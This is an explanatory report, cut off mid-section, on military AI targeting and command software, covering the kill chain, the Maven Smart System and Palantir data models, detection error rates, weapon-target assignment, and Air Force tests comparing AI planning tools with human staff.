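# AI Command Software Between People and Weapons: Targeting Platforms, Drone Swarms and Automated Defences

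## How weapons are commanded and where software fits in

AI command software is a loose name for programs that carry information, recommendations and orders between the people who direct armed forces and the weapons those forces use. Some of these programs merge the output of drones, satellites and radars into one map. Others pick out possible targets, suggest a weapon for each, coordinate groups of drones or fire defensive missiles. Some of this technology is old. Phalanx, a ship's gun that finds incoming threats by itself, entered service in 1980 (Sari, 2026). Machine learning, in which software learns from examples what a tank or a missile launcher looks like, is newer. Sari expects machine learning to extend automated targeting to more kinds of targets and terrain.

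All of this software serves an older activity called command and control (C2). C2 consists of the people, procedures and equipment by which a commander directs forces and learns what they are doing. It includes choosing targets and deciding how to respond to each, along with a good deal of clerical work. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the watchdog agency of the US Congress, describes operations centres where analysts read data from several systems on several screens and type them by hand into yet another system. The audit calls this "swivel chair" analysis. It persists partly because the incoming data differ in format and level of secrecy.

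### One engagement in six steps

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck carrying what could be a launch tube. Attacking it would involve six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) gives the fullest public account of it.

*Find* turns a detection into a potential target. Nobody knows yet whether the truck is a launcher, and operators may end up dropping the detection or adding what they found to the no-strike list. To *fix* it, operators point more sensors at the truck, confirm what it is, and measure its position accurately enough for a weapon to hit it. They also estimate how long it will stay vulnerable, since a launcher, unlike a bridge, can drive off. *Track* means keeping it in view. If the drone loses the truck behind cloud, the operators probably have to fix it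 again and may have to find it again.

The decision to attack comes in the step that the doctrine calls *target*. Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when troops may use force). They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, compare the available weapons and recommend an option, which someone with the authority then approves. This step can take a long time because it has so many requirements. In *engage*, the order goes to the chosen unit, which has to receive and understand it, and checks on the target's identity continue in case the scene changes. *Assess* is a first look at the result, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second attack.

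The steps can differ in length, and some can happen together. When one aircraft carries both the camera and the weapon, finding and fixing can be almost simultaneous, and the doctrine allows a much shorter approval process. For fleeting targets, it recommends "as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". Some of the human judgement about the truck is therefore made before anyone sees it. Weeks earlier, a commander may have decided that launchers take priority, which officers may approve a strike on one, and how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

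### Five stages of software

The kill chain describes a set of tasks, whether people or machines do them. The software that now does some of this work is easier to understand as five stages, though a single product often covers several.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging sensor data | Video, radar tracks, satellite images, intercepted signals, positions of friendly forces | One map, with a place and time for each object | Choosing the sources; comparing the map with the raw feeds |
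| Proposing a target | The merged picture and a model of what a launcher looks like | A marked object with a label, often with a score or rank | Confirming, relabelling or rejecting it; searching for objects the software left unmarked |
| Matching it to a weapon | The confirmed target; the position, range and fuel of each available weapon | A ranked list of options | Picking a lower-ranked option, asking for more checks, or refusing them all |
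| Passing on the order | The approved option | Instructions in a form that the receiving crew or machine can use | Withholding approval; cancelling before launch; a query from the crew |
| Autonomy on board the weapon | The order, its limits and the weapon's own sensor data | A route, an aim point and an attack | Setting the limits before launch; aborting while the radio link lasts |

In the launcher case, the merging stage might join the drone's video to a radar track from the same wood. A mistake here is hard to catch later. If the radar track belongs to a different vehicle that left an hour ago, the truck's record will contain a false history, which every later stage will use.

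Next, computer vision (machine-learning software that finds and labels objects in images) draws a box around the truck. An officer can reject the box if it is wrong, but has much less to work with when the software misses a launcher, because nothing on the screen marks it. Matching then produces a list of weapons, ranked by set criteria. If time to strike counts most, a nearby drone ranks first, even if a slower aircraft carries a smaller warhead that would spare the farmhouse next door.

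The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform. Its users can go from merged data to a strike order in one interface, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Passing on the order used to be mostly a matter of message formats. When the recipients are uncrewed, software also has to work out the details, because an instruction such as "watch this wood and stop any launcher from leaving" doesn't specify which drone flies where. The program that does this is called an orchestrator. The DIU (2026), a Pentagon innovation unit, describes it as a layer that translates a commander's intent into machine execution.

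Weapons vary widely in their onboard autonomy. A missile may fly to set coordinates. It may follow a truck that an operator has marked, correcting its course as the truck moves. Or it may arrive over a wood without an assigned truck, search, and attack whatever matches a stored description. Only in the last case does the weapon, rather than a person, choose the target.

In the US, these stages still run largely on systems that different services bought separately. The Pentagon's plan for joining them is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Combined" means with allies, "joint" means across the services, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Under the plan, an Army drone's sighting of the launcher could reach a Navy ship within range without anyone retyping it. GAO describes CJADC2 as a concept for connecting "selected" assets, not a system to buy, though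 people often describe the aim as linking every sensor to every effector (whatever acts on the target, such as a missile, gun, drone or jammer). Six years after the concept began in 2019, GAO's auditors found no framework to guide spending or measure progress, and found the services still building their own tools largely in isolation. The Pentagon has since asked for $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a companion platform to advance the plan. CSIS judged in 2026 that the complete version does not yet exist, although its evidence for the remaining obstacles comes mainly from the same GAO audit.

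### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about human control usually sort weapons by a person's position relative to a decision "loop". With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, attacks proceed unless a person stops them. With a human *out* of the loop, no person approves or stops attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the first two correspond roughly to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. US policy does not require a human in the loop, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although American officials often cite such a rule.

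The labels describe how a force uses a machine at least as much as the machine itself. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as operator-on-the-loop systems that can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Used that way, the drone has a human in the loop, though it could apparently operate without one.

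They are also too coarse to show how much control anybody has. In the launcher example, suppose first that software has scanned video from a long stretch of front, detected 300 vehicles, scored a dozen of them as probable launchers and shown the top three to an officer. The officer sees the truck, a label, a high score and a ten-second clip, and has half a minute to approve. The officer is a human in the loop by any definition, but the software chose the clip and left out footage from that morning of farm workers loading irrigation pipes onto the same truck. The officer has no reason to suspect that this footage exists.

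Software that prioritises targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt, makes the problem worse. Blanchard and Bruun add that a design choice can cause this distortion even without a technical fault or operator error.

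A commander might instead send a munition to search nine square kilometres of empty desert for twenty minutes. It is allowed to attack one type of launcher, which it recognises by shape and radio emissions, and it must ditch if it finds none. Nobody approves the strike, and nobody can stop it once the munition is out of radio range, so the human is out of the loop. Still, this commander has fixed the place, the time and the kind of object at risk, and may understand the possible consequences better than the officer with half a minute and a clip. Blanchard and Bruun list these limits (target type, duration and geographical range) among the ways to control an autonomous weapon before its use.

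*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns of a trend towards loosening those constraints.

Limits set beforehand can become outdated. Just Security describes a drone swarm (a group of drones that coordinate with one another) sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may attack them one by one, since the commander approved an attack on a formation. The desert commander faces a milder version of this problem if a convoy of refugees drives into the search area after launch. An approval screen at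 least gives someone a chance to notice the convoy, provided the screen shows it.

### From decision support to autonomous weapon

A decision-support system detects, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the ICRC (2022), it attacks when sensor data match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape and emissions of the launcher in the desert. Neither kind of system has to contain AI. Some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons, and decision-support programs built on hand-written rules long predate machine learning.

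Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ in what happens after a mistake. If decision-support software labels a water truck as a launcher, it produces a bad recommendation, which causes harm only if a person acts on it. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake, it attacks the truck unless something interrupts it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the safeguards must therefore differ. For autonomous weapons, they point to limits set before launch and ways to stop the weapon afterwards. For decision support, the test is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

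A small change can remove the need for human approval. Suppose the software has found a truck-mounted launcher, chosen a weapon and drafted the order, which an officer must click to approve. The unit then changes one rule so that orders against launchers with a score above 95 per cent go out without the click. The camera, detection model and missile are the same, but the system as a whole now selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

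The American Patriot air-defence missile has had a switch of this kind for years. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that the line between the two categories can depend on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements rather than on anything intrinsic to the machine. That seems right, and it complicates rules about "weapons". In the launcher example, the missile only flies to coordinates and the computer that chose the truck has no warhead, so an inspector who examined either one alone would not find an autonomous weapon.

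The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg obtained the text. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new edition describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it is not evidence that such systems are in service. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Both statements can be true, but the official's depends on a narrow meaning of "select", because software that shows an officer three trucks out of 300 has already done some selecting in the ordinary sense of the word.

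## Turning sensor data into candidate targets

The US military began using AI to find targets because it was recording far more than its analysts could watch. According to CSIS, some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan collected footage around the clock that nobody reviewed. Satellites added to the backlog. An executive at the imaging company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures.

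### Project Maven, its models and its platform

Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel at the Pentagon, wanted AI to sort through drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration, in which a model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration convinced Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. Its algorithms were running in Somalia by the end of the year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) tells this history in a review of Manson's (2026) book *Project Maven*. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year, and much of what the public knows about the programme's inner workings comes from her. CSIS also draws on her book, so the agreement between these accounts is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would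 be.

Cukor first turned to Google for detection algorithms and what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war". In 2018 Google employees found out about the work and protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the Maven work.

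Palantir, a data-integration company whose software Cukor had used in Afghanistan, took over the map display. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson says the company was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data, not just display it. The display was also controversial inside the Maven team, she told the Carnegie Endowment, and the armed services already had plenty of digital maps. Over about six months Palantir developed a pilot in competition with other companies, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System (MSS). Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He disputes this, and as far as Manson knows, no complaint against him was ever upheld.

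"Maven" can now mean the Pentagon programme, the programme's detection models, or the MSS platform that displays their results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery for the US government, has been responsible for producing computer-vision models. Palantir is the main software integrator for MSS. The platform can also take in detections from outside systems, as Palantir showed in an example it published in March 2026. So a detection shown in MSS may come from a model that Palantir did not build, and an accuracy figure for "Maven" probably describes one set of models on one test.

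### From a camera feed to a mark on the map

A targeting platform starts by collecting data feeds. In 2024, the version of MSS at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The figure of 179 counts connections, though, and different connections may carry the same picture or report. Such a platform can combine sources such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. During the war in Ukraine, Maven also took in social media posts, which helped American analysts judge local support for Russia.

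The software then has to match all the data to the same map and the same clock. To place a truck from a drone's video on the map, it needs the drone's position, the angle of the camera and the height of the ground. At a distance of ten kilometres, an error of half a degree in the camera angle can move the truck sideways by almost 90 metres. Accurate timing matters as much when the truck is moving, since a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in a minute. Height also causes trouble, because the same hilltop has a different height when measured from sea level, from the ground or from the ellipsoid, the smooth mathematical surface that satellite navigation uses. Palantir's *Create a Target*, a page of instructions for programmers, has a separate field for each of these measurements.

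The next step is detection, in which computer vision examines video one frame at a time. In Somalia, the first algorithms recognised an object in some frames and missed it in others, so the marks flickered on and off. The software also marked far too much, and the operators soon stopped using it. The Maven team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them tune it. They had to decide, for instance, whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. This won over some sceptics on the team, although Manson says the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

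Developers can remove flicker by having the software keep a mark on screen during frames in which the detector misses the object. This makes the display easier to watch, but the user no longer sees how often detection failed.

A drone that films a truck for ten minutes can produce thousands of detections, and the software has to work out which ones belong together so that the map shows one truck. Suppose a camera picks up the truck at 10:02 and a radar reports a vehicle two kilometres down the road at 10:04. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour would fit both reports, but so might several other vehicles on that road. If the software merges reports too readily, it will record the truck in places it never went. If it is too cautious, one launcher appears on the map as two, and a commander may send a second weapon after a launcher that does not exist.

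Linking the object to older intelligence can show things that no single sensor could. Kraus gives an example from 2011, well before Maven, when Palantir's software in Afghanistan combined records from different sources and showed that American forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

Finally, the candidate appears on the screen. In MSS, a yellow box surrounds the suspected object in the live imagery, and a user checks the label. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early trial in summer 2020 at Fort Liberty, an Army base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank, which soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed was correct. The trial showed that the sequence could work, but the tank was probably much easier to find than a launcher whose crew is trying to hide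 it.

### Palantir's ontology

Palantir's software brings all of this together in a data model the company calls an ontology. Palantir's *Core concepts* defines it as "a categorization of the world". It turns rows in separate databases into objects that stand for real things, each with a type and a set of properties. Palantir's *Types reference* uses the example of Heathrow, an object of the type "airport", whose properties include its name and country. Links connect objects, and actions define how people may change them.

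Palantir publishes a defence version of this model. According to unpublished company documents seen by CSIS, MSS runs on Palantir's platform, but outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon has set it up. The public documents show how the software can represent a target, but MSS may differ in the details.

In the defence version, the truck from the launcher example would become several linked records. One is the detection, which links to a single image. Palantir's *Overhead CV Detection* provides fields for the area where the detection occurred, the class of object, the model that found it, the type of satellite sensor and a confidence label of high, medium or low. Another record is the truck itself, which Palantir's *Targetable Entity* describes as a physical asset "with military significance". A third is the "target", which Palantir's *Target* defines as a task, a single attempt to have an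 effect on the truck. If the first attack misses, staff can open a second target for the same truck. By default, a target moves through five columns on a board: "identified", "prioritized", "in coordination", "in execution" and "complete".

Palantir links each target type to priorities, guidance on attack and standards for selecting targets. An analyst who changes a vehicle's label from "truck" to "launcher" may therefore also change how urgently the staff treat it and which rules they apply.

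Users make such changes through actions. Palantir's *Action types* gives the example of an action that changes an employee's role. Only authorised staff, such as those in human resources, may use it, and it notifies the old and new managers. A military unit could build an action called "confirm as launcher", restrict it to qualified image analysts, and have it alert the officers who plan strikes. The change then appears in every application that uses the record. This removes the retyping that GAO's auditors criticised and the copying errors it causes, but it also spreads a mistaken confirmation just as fast.

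The model's form for creating a target has optional fields that record how the target came about, including the name of the algorithm, the reason for the detection, and any instructions that somebody gave to a language model. Some people have told Manson that such tagged data could make forces more accountable, because investigators could trace each decision to its origin. That seems plausible if units fill in the fields and keep the logs, but there is no public information on whether they do.

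Confidence ratings are harder to transfer between systems. Palantir's *Intelligence* has developers convert each source's confidence rating to a scale from 1 to 5. An informant with a good record and an image model with a score of 0.87 might both get a 4. Users can then sort the records, but the informant's 4 is someone's opinion of a person while the model's is calculated, so they can be wrong for entirely different reasons.

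### Why most flags can be wrong

A detection model usually gives each possible object a score, and the software shows only those above a chosen threshold. Flagging a water truck as a launcher is a false positive, and missing a real launcher is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Suppose the software scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. It flags 90 per cent of the launchers, or 45, and misses the other five. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,950 vehicles, or about 100. The officer's screen now shows about 145 flags, of which 45, or 31 per cent, are correct.

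This happens because launchers are rare, and a small percentage of a very large group can outnumber a large percentage of a small one. The table compares this case with three others. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example: 50 launchers, 90% found, 1% of the rest flagged | 45 | 5 | about 100 | 31% |
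| Higher threshold: 70% found, 0.1% of the rest flagged | 35 | 15 | about 10 | 78% |
| Lower threshold: 98% found, 5% of the rest flagged | 49 | 1 | about 500 | 9% |
| Original threshold, but 500 of the 10,000 are launchers | 450 | 50 | 95 | 83% |

The detector is as good in the last case as in the first, but it works in an area with more launchers, perhaps around a missile base. A unit that learned to trust the software there would have good reason to trust it less after moving to an area with few launchers, though nothing on the screen would look different.

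The right threshold depends on how the flags will be used. An analyst who wants to know roughly where launchers might be can tolerate 500 false flags. But when the flags feed a list of things to attack, each false one puts somebody's lorry on that list, and people have to catch the error before the lorry is attacked.

A company could also describe the detector in the original example as 99 per cent accurate, since it labels about 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5 per cent on the same test. An accuracy figure means little without the numbers of misses, false alarms and real targets in the test.

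### Published accuracy figures

Few figures for military detection models are public, and no published set for Maven includes all three of these numbers. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect in its early deployment in Somalia. This is the share of flags that were wrong, as in the launcher example, but it comes from a first attempt with models that the programme has long since replaced.

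In the best-known comparison, reported in the press in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. Both figures are now out of date, and they were hard to interpret even then. "Correctly" could mean the share of real objects that Maven found, which would not show how many false detections it made, or the share of its labels that were right, which would not show how many objects it missed.

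No newer comparison of this kind seems to be public, and the more recent figures are about volume. GZERO Media (2026), summarising Manson's reporting, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It may be right, but its evidence is about speed and staff numbers, and it cites no error rate. If the error rate stayed the same, a fivefold increase in candidates would produce five times as many false ones.

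The Pentagon has not released current rates of misses and false alarms for Maven's models, a breakdown by terrain or type of object, or the thresholds that units use. How often users reject a flag is also unclear, though that rate would be a rough but useful check on the models' accuracy. According to Kraus, the programme's budget is classified, and reporters have tried for years to obtain its records under the Freedom of Information Act without success. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since an enemy who knew which disguises worked would use them, but that argument is weaker for an overall error rate from an old test.

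### How detection fails

Some failures begin with a poor camera image. The Pentagon tried to put Maven's algorithms on small drone boats so the boats could recognise Chinese warships. Manson told Hendrix that sea spray on the camera could sometimes stop the algorithm from tracking a ship. Fog and snow can have a similar effect because they hide or change the features the model learned to look for.

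Models also do worse in places unlike those in their training images. A detector that has seen launchers only on sand may rely partly on the contrast between a dark vehicle and pale ground, which disappears in a forest. According to GZERO World, one of Maven's known limits is that algorithms from one environment fail in another. The programme had this problem when its focus moved from deserts to the South China Sea, and it had to collect a huge new set of images of Chinese vessels. Senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw videos in which the retrained algorithms identified Chinese destroyers. Such videos show that the software can work, but provide little evidence of how often it does. The effort to install the algorithms on the drones went badly, partly because the drone makers preferred their own.

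Decoys can fool a detector even when it is working as designed, because an inflatable launcher has the shape the software looks for. If an enemy added 200 convincing decoys to the 10,000 vehicles in the launcher example, the detector would flag about 180 of them. The screen would then show roughly 325 flags, and only 14 per cent would be right. Decoys are cheap compared with launchers. A second type of sensor helps only if the decoy does not also imitate the launcher's heat or radar reflection.

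Other errors come from old records. A building that housed a headquarters three years ago may now be a clinic and still look the same from above. The detector will correctly report a building, but the reason for attacking it will be wrong because the record is out of date. Palantir's format for intelligence requires the time of each report, but a report from this morning may repeat an observation from last year.

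A record can also be complete and recent but badly wrong. Manson describes a 2001 American strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own location, and the missile hit the American operators who had called it in. The coordinates were valid, so checking their format would not have caught the error.

Combining several feeds is the usual protection against such mistakes, and it can work very well. In the launcher example, suppose a radar with the same error rates also checks every vehicle, and its mistakes are independent of the camera's. If the software shows only vehicles that both sensors flag, about 40 launchers remain and the false flags fall from 100 to about one. Nearly 98 per cent of the flags are then right, but the system misses about ten launchers instead of five.

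All of that gain depends on the two sensors making their mistakes independently. If the "radar report" is the camera's own detection, which another headquarters copied into its system and sent back, the second feed will always agree with the first. The screen will still show 145 flags, 100 of them false, but each will appear to have two sources. With 179 feeds, this duplication may be hard to notice.

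Palantir's format lets users link a report to whoever produced it, which would help an analyst see that several reports came from the same source, but the link is optional. The same report can also support several other assessments, including estimates of collateral damage. A mistaken report that a house is empty could therefore help put the house on the target list and also lower the estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill.

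## Turning a target into a strike order

Once an officer has confirmed that the truck is a launcher, somebody has to choose a weapon, get the strike approved and send the order. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the Maven Smart System lets one user do all of this on one screen. As CSIS describes it, the user selects a detection and sees which nearby aircraft, drones or other weapons could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike, and watches the result through live sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the process used to take eight or nine systems.

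A real unit divides these steps among several people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, describes the version that the 18th Airborne Corps developed, which sends a strike request up the chain of command for approval, passes approved targets to a firing unit, and stores the analysts' later assessment of the damage. Each user sees different data depending on their role and security clearance. The firing unit can be on the move. In a recent exercise, a rocket-launcher crew received targeting data through MSS while loading the launcher onto a transport plane, according to the U.S. Department of War.

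Time, distance and fuel help compare weapons, but they do not reflect warhead size or the people living near the target. CSIS writes that MSS shows civilian populations in the same interface, but does not say whether they affect the ranking.

### Which weapon for which target

Commanders often have more targets than they can attack at once. Operations researchers call the resulting puzzle the weapon-target assignment problem. In the textbook version, each target has a value in points and each weapon has a known chance of destroying each target. The aim is to leave as little value standing as possible:

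$$\min \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys it. The term $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ is assigned to target $j$ and 0 if it isn't, and each weapon can be assigned to only one target. A target survives only if every weapon sent against it fails, so the formula multiplies the weapons' probabilities of failure. This assumes that one weapon's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

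In this example, three identical munitions are available for two targets, the launcher (worth 10 points) and a radar (worth 6). Each munition has a 0.7 chance of destroying the target it is sent against. A target survives one munition 30 per cent of the time, two 9 per cent of the time and three 2.7 per cent of the time. There are four ways to divide the munitions between the targets.

| Munitions for the launcher | Munitions for the radar | Value left if the radar is worth 6 | Value left if the radar is worth 12 |
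|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.27 | 12.27 |
| 2 | 1 | **2.70** | 4.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 | **4.08** |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 | 10.32 |

With the radar at 6 points, the best plan sends two munitions to the launcher and one to the radar, which leaves 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7 points. If someone raises the radar's value to 12, the best plan for the same weapons and targets sends one to the launcher and two to the radar. The person who set that value has decided which target gets the second munition, perhaps weeks before the strike and without knowing that this radar exists.

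The values don't have to be exact. The plan stays the same for any radar value between 0.9 and 10, so it doesn't matter whether the radar is worth 6 or 8, but raising its value from 9 to 11 would change the strike.

The probabilities are also somebody's estimates. If the launcher's crew has dug it in and the real chance of destroying it is 0.4, the best plan is still two and one, but it leaves 5.4 points standing instead of the 2.7 the commander expected.

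A person can check four options by hand, but 20 different weapons and 10 targets give 10 to the power of 20 possible assignments, so software has to search for a good one without trying them all. Taking the targets one at a time and giving each the best weapon left is a simple shortcut that can produce poor results. Suppose the launcher and the radar are each worth 10 points, and the unit has one missile and one drone. The missile has a 0.9 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.8 chance of destroying the radar. The drone has a 0.8 chance against the launcher but only 0.1 against the radar. An officer who starts with the launcher will give it the missile, which leaves the drone for the radar. The expected value of the surviving targets is then 10 points, compared with 4 if the two weapons are swapped.

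This matters for MSS because CSIS describes its algorithm as one that ranks assets "for a given strike". If the software only does this, the top-ranked weapon could be best for the launcher but still the wrong one to use. The military may have other software that handles many targets together, but the public demonstrations involve a single target.

### Where limits on civilian harm enter

The formula above ignores harm to civilians, and planners can account for it in two ways. One is a limit, which rules out any option whose expected harm is too high. In the original example, staff might estimate that a second munition against the launcher would put too many people in a nearby farmhouse at risk. The best remaining plan is then one munition for the launcher and two for the radar. This plan leaves 3.54 points of military value intact instead of 2.7, so the commander can see that the limit gives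 up 0.84 points.

The other way is to add a penalty to the total for each munition that endangers the farmhouse. If the penalty is below 0.84 points per munition, the software still sends two munitions to the launcher. Between 0.84 and about 6.6 points it sends one, and above that it sends none.

If the software applies a penalty for expected harm, a valuable enough target can outweigh any amount of it. A limit on expected harm prevents this, but the software then ignores all harm below the limit, so it doesn't favour a strike that endangers nobody over one that falls just inside the limit. Planners could combine the two methods, but somebody would still have to set the penalty and the limit. Both methods also depend on an accurate estimate of harm.

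### Software against staff in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared software with human staff in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force said that software in the first experiment made planning seven times faster without more mistakes. In the second, in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to build software that ranks the available weapons for a target. They watched battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, choose weapons unaided. Crews using the new tools then competed with crews working without them, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

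Major General Robert Claude said that the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a reporter calculated from those figures that the software produced 400 times as many options per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, put the gain in speed at sixteen-fold. The two officers may have been measuring different things.

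They also differed on quality. Ohlund said that the software made errors about as often as people did. Claude said that some of the machine's options would not have worked, and that the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. A busy officer could easily miss that, because the weapon would be a sensible choice on a clear day. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that figure is a projection.

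Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 options during a fight, so the user will look at the first few. The most important measure is how often those few are right, and the published results don't include it.

More options can still help. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes a staff sergeant who would normally think of using a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew, but he had little training in using one. The article also lists risk to civilians among the dozens of things a battle manager weighs when choosing a weapon. It does not say whether the tools set a limit on that risk, weighed it against other factors or ignored it.

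In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel had to produce whole courses of action, which are proposed plans that set out forces, timing and supporting aircraft. Their tasks included planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

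This compares the best of several tools with the typical performance of the human staff. Henley gives no scores for the other tools and does not explain who judged whether a plan was viable. Ohlund listed further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the staff under stress. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and one airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool first converted every spreadsheet and written passage into a form its software could use.

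The experiment is also weak evidence that developers have fixed the problem with cloudy weather. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves.

The Air Force seems to have shown that software can combine well-prepared facts about an unfamiliar problem better than stressed staff can. That is useful because staff in a real war will often be stressed and facing something new, though their data will rarely be as well prepared. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

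In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. One identified objects, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the last drafted courses of action. A captain quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Linking tools also compounds their errors. If each of the three were right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody caught a mistake, the final plan would be right only about 73 per cent of the time.

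A later experiment put a Space Force officer in charge of the crew and collected data on the operators' workload. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the Air Force has designed the series so that successful tools can move to classified networks.

### What language models add

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans. Its simplest use in MSS is to let an analyst ask for something in plain language. For example, an analyst can type a question about which trucks have visited a certain wood at night, when they might otherwise have to set up a search with the right filters.

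The LLM tools that CSIS describes include one that answers questions about uploaded documents, another that lets units build their own assistants, and a third that helps staff find the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies, which is normally slow work. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that LLMs can also find patterns in thousands of detections over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and develop courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude has powered these functions, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon has put Claude's future role in doubt.

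Thunderforge, a separate Pentagon project, is meant to draft operations plans and orders and then test them in automated wargames, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a University of Oxford study (Drinkall, 2025). Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are building it.

### What language models leave out

In the third DASH experiment, Ohlund's team did not see the LLM tools make things up ("hallucinate"), which is the worry people raise most often about LLMs. The tools worked from a fixed set of data that people had checked. A newer test suggests that omissions are the bigger problem, at least in planning.

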